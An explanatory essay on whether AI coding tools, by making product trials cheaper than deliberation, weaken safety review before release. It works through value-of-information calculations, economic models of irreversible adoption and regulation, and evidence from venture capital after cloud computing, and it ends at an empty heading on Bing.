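# Safety review before release when trying an AI product costs less than deliberating about it

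## What safety review before release does, and why trying became cheap

In a safety review before release, someone judges whether a company may release a product to the public, and under what conditions. Policy writers also call this ex ante review. It takes the time of lawyers, privacy staff, security engineers and managers, which has not become much cheaper, while building software has. In 2025 and 2026 AI coding tools shortened some projects from months to days, so a company can often find out how people will react to a feature by building it and watching. This raises the question of whether cheaper building pushes AI developers, and the companies that deploy their models, to test on live users what they would once have reviewed first.

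Building a feature can now take less time than discussing it. *AI-Native Development*, an essay by an employee of Buffer, which makes software for managing social media posts, describes a feature that the team debated for weeks and then shelved because the design proposals, architecture reviews and rounds of feedback made it look like too much work. A colleague then built a working version in less than a day with Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. That version still needed cleanup and proper tests before customers could use it.

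### Prototypes, trials and who bears the risk

The Buffer employee made a prototype. People also use "testing" and "trying things out" to describe several other practices, which put different people at risk.

| Term | Meaning | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | A working version that a team builds to learn from, and that need not reach any outside user | The builders, who may waste their time |
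| Trial | Exposing some real users to a product or change in order to learn its effects | Those users, and anyone their use affects |
| A/B test | A trial that assigns users at random to two versions and compares how they behave | Users in whichever group has the worse version |
| Staged rollout | Release to a growing share of users, with the option to stop at each step | The earliest users first |
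| Testing in production | Relying on live use, with monitoring and reversal, to find faults that review might have found earlier | Whoever is using the product when a fault appears |

Companies combine these. Scofield, writing for Statsig, a vendor of experimentation software, describes customers who build a feature quickly with AI and put the code on the live system behind a switch that hides it from all users. Once they have checked that it does not interfere with anything else, they launch it to some users as an A/B test.

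Advocates of fast building often move from prototype to trial without noting the difference. For example, Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, advised teams in his AI newsletter to build many features, "quickly check if they look good, ship them to users if so", and learn from the feedback (Ng, 2023, *AI at the Speed of Prompting*). He added that developers should carefully evaluate systems that carry a risk of nontrivial harm, such as bias or a privacy violation, before deploying them widely. But someone has to decide which systems carry such a risk, and that decision is itself a small safety review.

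Two years later, *How Large Companies Can Move Fast in AI* (Ng, 2025) proposed a middle course, a "sandbox" that can be simply a set of written policies. The policies might limit a team to testing its product on employees, and perhaps on outsiders who have signed a confidentiality agreement, with no access to sensitive information. Within those limits, the team needs nobody's permission. In effect, the company reviews a class of experiments once, in advance, and the people who take part know they are testers.

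### What reviewers can do that a trial cannot

Reviewers can block a product before anyone is exposed to it. A company running a trial learns about the product only by exposing people to it, so if the product is dangerous, the company finds out from people it has already harmed.

Reviewers can also ask who might be harmed, including people who never use the product. Suppose an AI email assistant occasionally sends someone's confidential details to the wrong recipient. An A/B test comparing users with and without the assistant may show that those who have it like it and write more email, but the test won't measure the harm to the person whose details leaked, because that person is in neither group.

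A trial is likely to miss a rare harm because it includes too few users. If a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has about a one-in-ten chance of including even one case, and staff could easily mistake that case for an ordinary complaint. Trials can also end before slow harms appear. Rydberg manages Confidence, the experimentation software that Spotify uses and sells. In *When AI writes the code, who decides what ships?*, Rydberg argues for the other side but concedes that a feature that quietly drives users away can take weeks or months to show up, and then only if someone is measuring. Companies have a commercial reason to measure lost users, but less reason to measure a slow harm that doesn't reduce use of the product.

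A review can also record who approved a release and what they knew at the time. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) lists accountability among the jobs people must keep, however much checking they hand to machines, because nobody can page a model when something breaks at night.

Reviewers are often poor at prediction, though, which is a strong argument for trials. Spotify runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, each testing a change that someone there thought worth launching. By Rydberg's figures, the company rolls back 42% of those on Confidence after "guardrail" metrics, which track unintended damage, get worse. Only about 12% improve what they were meant to improve.

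Corporate review also tends to protect the company. The privacy, marketing, financial and legal reviews that Ng describes exist to stop a small team from leaking sensitive information, damaging the brand, hurting revenue or attracting regulators. Of these, only the leak directly harms outsiders. Ng argues that start-ups can reasonably move faster because they have so little to lose. That is true of their own losses, but the people they test their products on may have as much to lose as a large company's customers.

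### How building became cheap

In the 2023 letter, Ng argued that managers should plan carefully when a system takes six months to build, and go ahead only if the investment looks worthwhile. If it takes one day, they should build it, see whether it succeeds and throw it away if it does not. Ng was writing about a narrow kind of product, such as a tool that tracks the mood of customers' emails. Developers once had to label thousands of examples and train a model for weeks to make such a tool, but they could now prompt an existing language model instead.

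By August 2025 the claim covered software in general. Ng said that he and friends now built in a weekend what used to take six engineers three months, according to Briefly's *Andrew Ng says the real bottleneck in AI startups isn't coding*. Lecture slides that Ng used at Stanford that autumn give a more cautious estimate, with a tenfold gain for prototypes but only a 50% gain for writing and maintaining production software. They include advice to students to build 20 prototypes to see what works.

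The software developer Simon Willison makes the same distinction between rough and finished work in *Writing code is cheap now*, a guide from early 2026. He argues that new code has become almost free, but that good code still costs a good deal more. Good code works, and its developers have checked that it does. It also handles errors predictably, has tests and documentation, and meets the security and accessibility standards the product needs. Willison still advises developers to distrust the instinct that an idea isn't worth the time, and to have an agent try it anyway. His later talk, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), dates the turning point for coding models to November 2025.

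OpenAI has published a detailed account of one product from that period, the Android version of its video-generation app Sora. Hum and Marsan (2025), in *How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days*, report that four engineers worked with Codex, the company's coding agent, which by their estimate wrote 85% of the project. Employees had a build after 18 days. The public launch followed ten days later, on November 5, 2025, and Android users made more than a million videos in the first 24 hours. A production app of this kind, they write, would typically occupy many engineers for months. The team did have a head start, since Sora already ran on iPhones and Codex could translate much of the existing code. Hum and Marsan discuss reliability and architecture at length and safety review not at all. OpenAI may have done most of that work for the iPhone release. (The company withdrew Sora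 in April 2026.)

Anthropic reports an even shorter time for Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who do not program. The head of Claude Code told Fortune (2026) that the team built it in about a week and a half, although some prototypes already existed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code*.

Companies that sell coding tools have an incentive to publicise their fastest projects, and independent measurements are more mixed. In early 2025 a randomised trial by the research organisation METR found that AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19%. METR (2026) ran a new experiment but called the result unreliable because so many developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. It thinks developers probably gain more from the tools than they did a year earlier.

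The broadest evidence comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year before. Adopting the full range of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. The economists attribute the drop-off to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and launching apps. Their model gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which is low enough that extra code adds little unless human effort grows with it.

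### Slow building as a brake

When code took months to write, other people had months to hear about a project and object to it. *When Shipping Becomes Too Easy*, an essay from the AI company Mozilla.ai, makes this argument from the point of view of product managers. In many teams, it says, nobody has the standing to slow things down, because speed is easier to see than quality. According to the essay, AI did not cause this weakness but removed a "natural governor" on it, the time software used to take to write. The team's speed then harms users "through broken workflows, lost trust, or data they did not expect to expose".

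The essay offers no data, and the expense of building a product was a crude check. It delayed Buffer's harmless feature as much as it would have delayed a dangerous one. But it made companies justify a project before spending money on it, and a funding meeting gave someone the chance to ask whether the product was safe. A team that can skip that meeting loses the chance unless the company arranges another.

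### Five links and a rival explanation

The hypothesis that cheap trying weakens safety review is a chain, and it could break at any of its links:

1. Building gets cheaper.
2. Trials on live users multiply.
3. Reviewers do not multiply or speed up to match.
4. The results of trials displace reviewers' judgement.
5. Harms to outsiders go uncounted.

There is strong evidence that building has become cheaper, especially for prototypes, but it is less certain that companies are running more trials. Staff at Fyxer, a start-up that sells an AI email assistant, ran 541 experiments in twelve months with the help of AI coding, according to GrowthBook, which supplied the testing software. But the rise in releases was a modest 30%, and Demirer and colleagues also found that people's total use of new apps did not grow, even though app marketplaces gained new apps. Neither figure counts trials directly,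 since a company can run an A/B test on its website without publishing a release. Users' time also limits trials. Ng observes in The Batch (2026) that a coding agent may produce a new version every few minutes, while feedback from outside users usually takes hours or longer, and sometimes weeks. Each test also needs enough users to give a reliable answer, and Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that this already kept Meta from testing everything it wanted to.

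It is well documented that code reviewers are falling behind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that a typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also calls human code review "a new bottleneck". Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers, collected by Faros AI, which sells tools in this market. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review took more than five times as long, and the number of changes merged with no review at all rose by 31%, though nobody had decided to stop reviewing. But code reviewers mostly look for bugs, while safety reviewers judge questions such as whether a chatbot is fit for teenagers. The code figures therefore make a similar backlog in safety review plausible but don't show that one exists.

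Some people in the industry openly recommend relying less on judgement before release. Rydberg argues that people cannot review every change when AI generates hundreds a week, and proposes guardrail metrics as the alternative. On this account, experiments become the last point at which human judgement governs what reaches users. VentureBeat reported that Ng told a conference audience in June 2025 that he tends to add safety measures and guardrails "later", once a project has proved itself in the sandbox. His approach keeps the public out until then, unlike Rydberg's, which needs the public to take part.

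The last step in the argument depends on an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. A company that weighs a trial against a review will count its engineers' hours and its own legal exposure. Unless a law or contract makes it pay for harm to others, it has little financial reason to count that harm. This omission distorts the choice more as the trial costs the company less.

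Competition is the main alternative explanation for weaker review. A company that fears losing a market may cut review short however much a product costs to build, and Anthropic expects that, without global coordination, companies and governments will make difficult safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure. The two causes are hard to separate, because lower building costs also let rivals copy a product sooner. But if competition is the cause, reviews should shrink when a rival is about to launch, and should shrink even for frontier models, which remain very expensive to train. If the ease of trying products is the cause, review should weaken first for small, easily reversed changes, including at companies with no close rival. Sora for Android fits both explanations, because Codex made it quick to build and a growing number of people had registered for the app before OpenAI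 had built it.

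## When a trial is worth more than deliberation

A company that is unsure about a feature can release it, shelve it or find out more first, by asking reviewers or trying it on some users. Finding out more takes time and money, and a live trial may also hurt people. Whether it is worth doing depends on how much it is likely to improve the decision. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, showed in 1966 how to put a price on that improvement, and health economists now use the same approach to decide which studies deserve funding.

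Information has value only if it could change what someone does. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a policy that would halve air pollution from transport. Officials will adopt it if they expect it to prevent more than 500 strokes a year. Their best estimate is 375, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 800, so for now they should not adopt it. If a perfect study showed that the figure was 300, they would gain nothing from it, because they would still not adopt the policy. If it showed 700, they would adopt the policy and gain the equivalent of 200 strokes prevented, since the first 500 only offset the policy's cost.

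Nobody knows in advance what a study will find, so the calculation averages over the possible answers. Let θ stand for the unknown facts, a for the action, and B(a, θ) for the net benefit of that action if those are the facts. Then:

Value of perfect information = E[maxₐ B(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[B(a, θ)]

E means the average, weighted by how likely the decision-maker thinks each possibility is. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the facts and then picks the best action. The second is the result of whichever action looks best beforehand. A real study yields only some data, Z, which shift people's beliefs without settling the matter:

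Value of imperfect information = E[maxₐ E[B(a, θ) | Z]] − maxₐ E[B(a, θ)]

The inner average is the benefit the decision-maker expects after seeing the data. Jackson and colleagues then subtract the cost of the study. If the remainder is positive, the study is worth doing.

### One feature, two sets of accounts

Suppose a feature is worth $10 million to its maker and has a one-in-ten chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, a full release does $200 million of damage, mostly to other people.

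| | Society | A maker who bears a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of releasing now | 10 − (0.1 × 200) = −10 | 10 − (0.1 × 20) = 8 |
| Best choice without more information | Don't release: 0 | Release: 8 |
| Average result after learning the truth | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Value of perfect information | 9 − 0 = 9 | 9 − 8 = 1 |

Society should be willing to pay up to 9 for a perfect safety review, but the maker only up to 1. If the review costs 2 in staff time and delay, the maker will skip it and release the feature, even though the review's value to society exceeds its cost.

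A maker that bears less than a twentieth of the harm gains nothing from learning whether a feature is harmful. Its share of the harm would be less than 10, which is less than the feature earns, so it would go ahead even if it knew the feature was harmful.

### What a clean trial justifies

Now suppose the maker can run a free trial that catches half of all harmful features and never raises a false alarm. Of every 100 such features, the 90 harmless ones pass, and so do five of the ten harmful ones. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a feature is harmful from 10% to 5 in 95, or about 5.3%. Releasing a feature that passes brings a benefit of 10 but does about 10.5 of harm on average. Society should refuse to release the feature whether or not the trial finds a problem, so the trial has no value to society.

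To find how good the trial would have to be, let s be the share of harmful features that it catches. If the maker releases after every clean result, the harmless features bring 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. The harmful features that slip through, a proportion 0.1 × (1 − s), lose 190 each. The total is

9 − 19(1 − s) = 19s − 10

which is positive only if s is above 10/19, or about 0.53. Beyond that point the trial quickly becomes valuable. One that catches 80% of harmful features is worth 5.2 to society.

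The maker values the same trial differently because it was going to release the feature anyway. Each harmful feature that the trial catches saves the maker 10, so the trial that catches half of them is worth 0.5 to it. The maker will run the trial and release the feature if the trial finds no harm. Society then loses 0.5 on average, which is far better than the 10 it loses when the maker releases without checking, but worse than if the maker had shelved the feature.

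So far we have assumed that the trial harms nobody. Suppose instead that it accounts for a tenth of the use the feature would ever get, perhaps because a tenth of users take part. During the trial, society gains 1 and expects harm of 2, a net loss of 1. Only nine-tenths of the later gain remains to make up for that loss, so the trial is worthwhile only if 0.9 × (19s − 10) is more than 1. This raises the required detection rate to about 0.58. The maker, however, gains 1 during the trial and expects to bear only 0.2 of the harm, so it expects a net gain of 0.8 even before counting anything it learns.

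### Slow harms and rare ones

A trial can't catch harms that appear only after it ends. If half of harmful features do their damage that late, the trial can catch at most half of them, however many people take part, so in the example a clean result could never justify release.

A trial can miss rare harms even when it has thousands of users. If a harm affects each user independently with probability p, the chance that all n users in a trial escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A trial of 10,000 users with no injuries therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only injury rates above 3 in 10,000. If the product then goes to 100 million people, the trial result is still consistent with 30,000 injuries. A company needs about 300,000 users in its trial to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects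 one user in 100,000, and on average three of those users will be hurt.

Counting cases isn't always enough either. Many of the harms people fear from AI products, such as fraud or a mental health crisis, also happen to people who don't use the products, so the company has to compare rates. Suppose one person in 1,000 would suffer the harm anyway and the product adds one case per 100,000 users. An A/B test would need more than 150 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A reviewer can notice that the product mishandles confidential data before anyone uses it.

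Small trials can still make commercial sense when a few ideas bring most of the gains, as at Microsoft's search engine Bing. A company in that position may do better to test many ideas briefly than a few thoroughly. But brief tests on small groups are the most likely to miss harms that are rare or slow to appear.

### When a review adds to a trial

Reviews also miss some harmful features. If a review and a free trial each catch half of them, how much the review adds depends on whether it catches the same half as the trial.

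| Which harmful features they catch | Caught by at least one | Value of the pair to society | What the review adds for the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both catch the same half | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Each catches half, independently of the other | 75% | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| Each catches the half that the other misses | 100% | 9 | 0.5 |

If the review and the trial catch the same features, they are substitutes, and the company might as well use the cheaper one. This is probably close to the truth for crashes and confusing designs, which soon show up in how users behave, but much less true of leaks that hurt people outside the trial or harms that take a year to develop. A trial can also show what thousands of users will do with a product, which reviewers may fail to predict. When the two catch different faults, they can be worth a great deal to society together even if each is worthless alone. But the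 company will pay for the review only if it costs less than the figure in the last column.

A cheap trial can even lead a maker to drop a better review. Suppose a review catches 90% of harmful features and costs the maker 0.6. If the maker cannot run a trial, it will pay for the review, which saves it 0.9 on average and so leaves it 0.3 better off. If it can run the free trial that catches half, the trial alone leaves it 0.5 better off. Doing both leaves it only 0.4 better off, even if the trial catches everything the review misses. The maker therefore drops the review, and the average result for society falls from 6.5 to −0.5, before counting any harm done during the trial.

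Everyone in this example is careful and judges the odds correctly, but the maker counts only a tenth of the harm. The same free trial would have helped if the review had cost 1 or more, because the maker would then have released the feature without any check. Whether cheap trials make products safer or more dangerous therefore depends on what companies were doing before.

### Waiting before an irreversible step

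The example also assumes that the maker can stop the harm by withdrawing the feature. Economists first studied irreversible choices in connection with wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wilderness that nobody could later restore. If people will learn more about what the land is worth, the case for waiting is stronger than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests, even for someone who does not mind risk, because preserved land can still be developed later. The OECD calls the extra value of waiting "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

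Suppose the feature has a one-in-ten chance of harm, as before, and that people will learn whether it is harmful after a tenth of its useful life. If the maker releases it at once and can never withdraw it, society loses 10 on average. If the maker waits until people know, society forgoes a tenth of the benefit but avoids all of the harm, which leaves an average gain of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the maker releases it at once and can withdraw it completely once it is known to be harmful, society gains 7.1 on average. That is a little worse than waiting, but much better than never releasing it.

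Waiting is the best choice here only because people will learn the truth whether or not anyone uses the feature. Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985) later named "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. If people can learn the truth only from use, they learn nothing by waiting, and the reversible release becomes the best choice.

Switching off a software feature doesn't necessarily undo its effects. A company can often do the former within minutes, but it can't take back a leaked medical record or a model that people have already downloaded. Habits can be just as hard to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) suggest in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that once secondary schools have adopted tools like ChatGPT, it may be impossible to remove them even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

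Waiting has drawbacks of its own, which depend on whether people are already exposed to the risk. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* compares toxicity tests by how long they take as well as by their cost and precision, with an instantaneous, perfect test as the benchmark. A slow test of a chemical already in use prolongs people's exposure. Similarly, a slow review of a live AI feature prolongs users' exposure to any risk, while a slow review of an unreleased feature delays its benefits but exposes nobody.

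### Learning by release

Many AI developers believe they can learn about some risks only once people use a product. In an interview published by Bloomberg Businessweek in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected serious problems in cybersecurity and biology in the short term, and long-term risks that were hard even to imagine. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn."

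Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, contrasts learning by doing, which requires real use, with "lab learning", in which researchers look for harms without releasing the product. Lab learning works well for drugs and building materials because they behave much the same outside the lab. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product. A lab study might show that a chatbot makes it harder for teachers to assess students, and that this could discourage students from working, but not whether the chatbot would give students new and better ways to learn over the longer term. Gans adds that harms found in live use are clearly real, which gives regulators a stronger reason to act.

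This supports some learning by release, but not Altman's use of the word "only". Before release, a company can hire experts to attack a model and find out whether it helps with hacking or weapons, without involving the public. A single failure in either area could also do great and permanent damage, so these are poor places to rely on learning from mistakes.

Gans models the argument with two equal periods. In the first, a planner who cares about everyone decides what share of the population adopts AI. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out equals that share, so adoption by a tenth of the population gives a one-in-ten chance and full adoption gives certainty. If the planner finds harm and adoption is reversible, AI use stops in the second period.

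In the feature example, full adoption loses 10 on average in the first period, and the information gains at most 9 in the second, so the planner holds back. If the chance of harm is 8% instead of 10%, adoption loses 6 and the information gains 9.2 (ignoring any discount for the future), so the planner goes ahead solely for the information.

The case for a trial in Gans's model doesn't extend to small trials, because they seldom reveal anything. When adoption is reversible, the planner therefore does best by having either everyone or no one adopt AI. With the original 10% chance of harm, about 53% of the population would have to adopt AI before an absence of bad news could justify continuing.

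Acemoglu and Lensman reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They model an economy in which each sector decides when to switch to a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't go back. As time passes without a disaster, the planner's estimate μ of the chance that one is coming falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

where λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if there were going to be one. In their illustration the estimate starts at 20%, and a disaster, if it is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. By this formula, 20 quiet years bring the estimate down to about 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and that damages would range from one to five times a sector's output. The planner should then spread adoption over about 40 years if the new technology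 grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for more patience because the potential damage grows along with the technology's abilities. Private firms that ignore part of the damage adopt too soon, and sometimes in the wrong order, since the most profitable uses may also be the most harmful.

The two models differ mainly in where knowledge comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, it arrives with time, however few sectors adopt the technology. They chose this assumption for simplicity, though they also argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach people something, and leave the case for experiments to future work. Gans compares how each assumption changes first-period adoption, relative to a planner who has no way to learn:

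| How the planner learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; some pessimists start sooner |
| From the lab, or with time | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

An optimist here is a planner who, on present knowledge, expects the benefits to exceed the harm. In the irreversible case, the best choice can be to release the product to only some people, so small trials have a role. This is consistent with *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for general readers, which warns that AI's effects may be hard to reverse and recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

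Both models also describe what should be done by a planner who counts everyone's losses. A company that releases a product to learn from it can get the same information but has less reason to act on it. In the feature example, a company that bears less than a twentieth of the harm would keep the feature running even after learning that it was dangerous.

### When developers are more optimistic than society

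Developers and regulators often disagree about how dangerous a product is, and Guerreiro and colleagues model this disagreement. In their model, one developer sells licences for an AI system to some or all of N households over two periods. Each licence benefits its user but may also harm every household, such as by making fraud easier or politics more polarised. The developer bears little or none of this wider harm and also thinks it less likely than society does. It therefore releases some products to everyone at once when society would rather test them first.

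In the first period, the developer can limit release to a group of m test users. This "beta test" is a trial in the sense used here, since it exposes real users. The probability that it produces information is

(m/κ)^α

up to κ users, when information becomes certain. The exponent α is less than one, so the first testers contribute the most. If α is 0.5 and κ is 10,000, for example, 100 testers give a one-in-ten chance of learning something and 2,500 give an even chance. This is why small trials do so much better here than in Gans's model. The information is incomplete even when it arrives, and harm in the first period may be higher or lower than harm in the long run.

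When immediate release looks like a loss, the best policy in this model is always to test on at least a few people. That result depends on testing having no fixed cost. The economists note that with a fixed cost, developers would neither test nor release some products. If building were cheaper, developers would presumably test some of those products.

The developer also tests on too many people. It weighs the later gain it expects from the information against the expected loss on each test user. It expects better news than society does and counts less of the harm to others, so its ratio of gain to loss is higher. If α is 0.5, the test size rises with the square of that ratio, so a developer whose ratio is twice society's would use four times as many test users, up to the limit κ.

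Economists' usual remedy is a tax equal to the harm, which makes the developer treat other people's losses as its own. In the model, a tax on actual damage works perfectly if the developer and society agree about the risk. It fails if the developer is more optimistic than society, because the developer doesn't expect to pay. Suppose the maker in the earlier example had to pay for all 200 of the harm but put the chance of harm at 1% instead of 10%. It would expect to pay 2, the same as when it bore a tenth of the harm, and it would release just as readily. The tax works even less well if the developer can't be made to pay more than it earns from sales.

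A regulator could instead tax developers in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. This can stop a harmful full release, but it doesn't lead developers to run tests of the right size. To do that, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to each developer's private beliefs. More optimistic developers would owe more, so all developers would have reason to pretend to be more pessimistic than they are. A single rate that was right on average would still be too high or too low for most developers.

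The rule that does achieve the best result has two stages:

1. If society's expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it permits only a test, and caps the number of users at the level that is best for society.
2. After the test, the regulator uses the results to approve full release or order the product's withdrawal.

The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and so will test on as many people as the cap allows. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as a real example of a developer limiting release to learn.

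The rule demands a lot of the regulator, which must estimate the benefits, the risk and how much a test of a given size would reveal, and must be able to order a withdrawal that ends the harm. The model also oversimplifies irreversible releases. It represents them by giving the second period no weight, which makes information worthless by assumption. The regulator then approves products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and bans the rest. This leaves out the option of waiting while evidence arrives from elsewhere, which Arrow and Fisher studied, and the option of a small test that permanently harms a few people but informs the decision for everyone else.

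In the 2025 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, "beta testing" also covered red-teaming, in which hired experts attack a system. The 2026 version leaves out red-teaming for simplicity, so it can't show when experts would make a live test unnecessary. An even earlier version, described in Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024), recommended combining tests with limited liability for harm. Rebelo said then that testing every trivial change would be like running a new clinical trial because an aspirin pill had changed colour. The two-stage rule avoids this by letting low-risk products skip testing. But someone has to decide which products are low-risk, as with Ng's exception for risky systems, and there will be more products to assess as building them gets cheaper.

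## Two earlier falls in the cost of trying: cloud start-ups and Bing search tests

Trying out a product became much cheaper in two other settings well before AI could write software. When cloud computing made internet companies cheap to start, venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, backed more of them and supervised each one less. Economists argued that Microsoft should test more ideas on its search engine Bing, where an A/B test costs little to run, and screen out fewer beforehand.

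### Venture capital after the cloud

In the 1990s the founders of an internet company had to buy servers, networking gear and database software before they knew whether anyone wanted their product. In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in small amounts, so a start-up could rent very little at first and pay for more as its users multiplied. This mainly cut the cost of finding out whether a business would work, although renting cost more per unit than owning. Dropbox kept its customers' files on Amazon's machines until 2015, then moved them to its own because that was cheaper at its size.

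Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, used the launch of Amazon's cloud services as a natural experiment. Cheap rented computing helped companies that worked mostly online, such as software makers and web retailers, but did little for those developing drugs or semiconductors. They sorted industries into these two groups and compared the first funding rounds of nearly 9,000 American start-ups in 2002–05 with those in 2006–10. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the less affected industries from the change in the more affected ones, using the former as an estimate of what would have happened anyway.

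The number of start-ups raising a first round rose from about 375 a year to more than 700 in the affected industries, and from 350 to about 450 in the others. If the number in the affected industries had grown only as fast as in the others, it would have reached about 480 a year, so the cloud can account for roughly 220 of the 325 extra start-ups.

The method gives the wrong answer if something else affected the same industries at the same time. Ewens and colleagues found no sign that the two groups were diverging before 2006. Their results also held when they left out either start-ups connected with smartphone apps or the year 2009, when the financial crisis hit venture capital.

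First funding rounds in the affected industries shrank by about 20% relative to those in other industries, with estimates ranging from 15% to 27%. Among companies that lasted at least three years, the total raised caught up with that in other industries by the third year, so the companies had not become cheaper to run at full size.

Investors also became less involved. The table shows the percentage-point change in outcomes in the affected industries relative to the other industries, after allowing for differences between investment firms.

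| Outcome | All investors | Investors already active before 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Investor takes a board seat at the first round | −3 (not significant) | −5 |
| Start-up later raises more money or reaches a sale or flotation | −2 (not significant) | −5 |
| Start-up fails by the end of 2015 | +1 (not significant) | +5 |

Only the changes among established investors are large enough to rule out chance. These changes are still striking, because the firms had built their business on close involvement and could have carried on as before. In one version of the estimates, established investors became about a fifth less likely to take a board seat. The founders investors backed were also about two years younger on average, and fewer of them had started a company before.

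### Why close supervision stopped paying

Ewens and colleagues explain the change with a two-stage bet. Suppose a start-up needs $4 million to show that its idea works. If it succeeds, it needs another $10 million for a 40% chance of a $100 million sale. A start-up that passes the first stage is therefore worth (0.4 × 100) − 10 = $30 million. If X is the cost of the first stage in millions and p is the chance of passing it, investors should put up the money only if

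p × 30 > X

At a cost of $4 million, p has to be above 13.3%. If the cloud cuts the cost to $2 million, p only has to be above 6.7%, so start-ups with p between 6.7% and 13.3% become worth backing.

Supervision is harder to justify when a start-up is unlikely to succeed. Suppose supervising a start-up closely from the beginning takes $1 million of a partner's time. At the lower cost, a start-up with a 10% chance of passing the first stage is worth (0.1 × $30 million) − $2 million = $1 million to its investors. Supervision would use up that whole gain unless it raised the chance of success, and it would have to raise it by a third, to 13.3%, to pay for itself. If the investors wait until the first stage is over, they need to supervise only one such start-up in ten, at an average cost of $100,000 per start-up funded. A firm also has only so many partners, and each can sit on only so many boards.

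If investors were backing more start-ups that were unlikely to succeed, the ones that survived should have risen more in value between funding rounds, because their success was less expected. In the example, a start-up with a 20% chance of passing the first stage becomes five times as valuable when it passes, and one with a 10% chance becomes ten times as valuable. The economists found that these step-ups in value were nearly 20% higher in the affected industries than in the others, though they had the valuations needed to measure them for only about 1,100 start-ups.

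The step-ups also help to distinguish the effect of cheaper trials from that of competition, the main rival explanation for weaker review. If competition among investors had simply pushed up the price of first rounds, the step-ups should have shrunk. New, less careful investors can't explain the whole change, because established firms also changed their behaviour in the affected industries relative to their own deals elsewhere.

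Inexperienced founders arguably need the most guidance, and they were now getting less of it from their investors. Accelerators filled part of the gap. They put start-ups through a fixed mentoring programme in batches, ending with a public pitch to investors. Teaching start-ups together spreads the cost of advice across the batch. Ewens and colleagues cite estimates ranging from 300 to more than 2,000 accelerators by the time of their study. The first, Y Combinator, opened in 2005, slightly before Amazon's cloud services, so the cloud can't be the only reason accelerators exist. They show that supervision can also come to cost less, but their mentors aim to help founders succeed and have no particular duty to the start-ups' customers.

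Money also moved towards ideas that investors could test quickly. By the deal counts above, the affected industries' share of new deals rose from about 52% to 61%. Other industries, including drugs and energy, had a smaller share of deals, but their total number of deals did not fall. Investors may wait many years to learn whether a cancer therapy or a renewable energy technology works, and the cloud did not shorten that wait. Y Combinator's founder, Paul Graham, said in 2008 that it had not funded any biotech start-ups because they were still expensive to start.

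Investors could leave supervision until later because the most they could lose on a failed start-up was their stake. The model values failure at zero, never less. Suppose the start-up with a 10% chance of success also has a 1% chance of doing $200 million of damage to its customers. It is still worth $1 million to its investors, but the expected damage is $2 million. Once harm to others is counted, start-ups that become viable only when trials get cheaper are especially likely to have a negative expected value, because they offer investors little expected profit to offset that harm. Some will also benefit customers in ways that investors don't profit from. The study measures neither these benefits nor the harm to others.

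The venture capital case is therefore good evidence that cheaper trials can lead people to look less closely at each one, even when they have years of experience and their clients' money at stake. It does little to show that this is safe, because waiting for the first result before supervising makes sense only if nothing terrible can happen before then.

### Why Bing might test more and screen less

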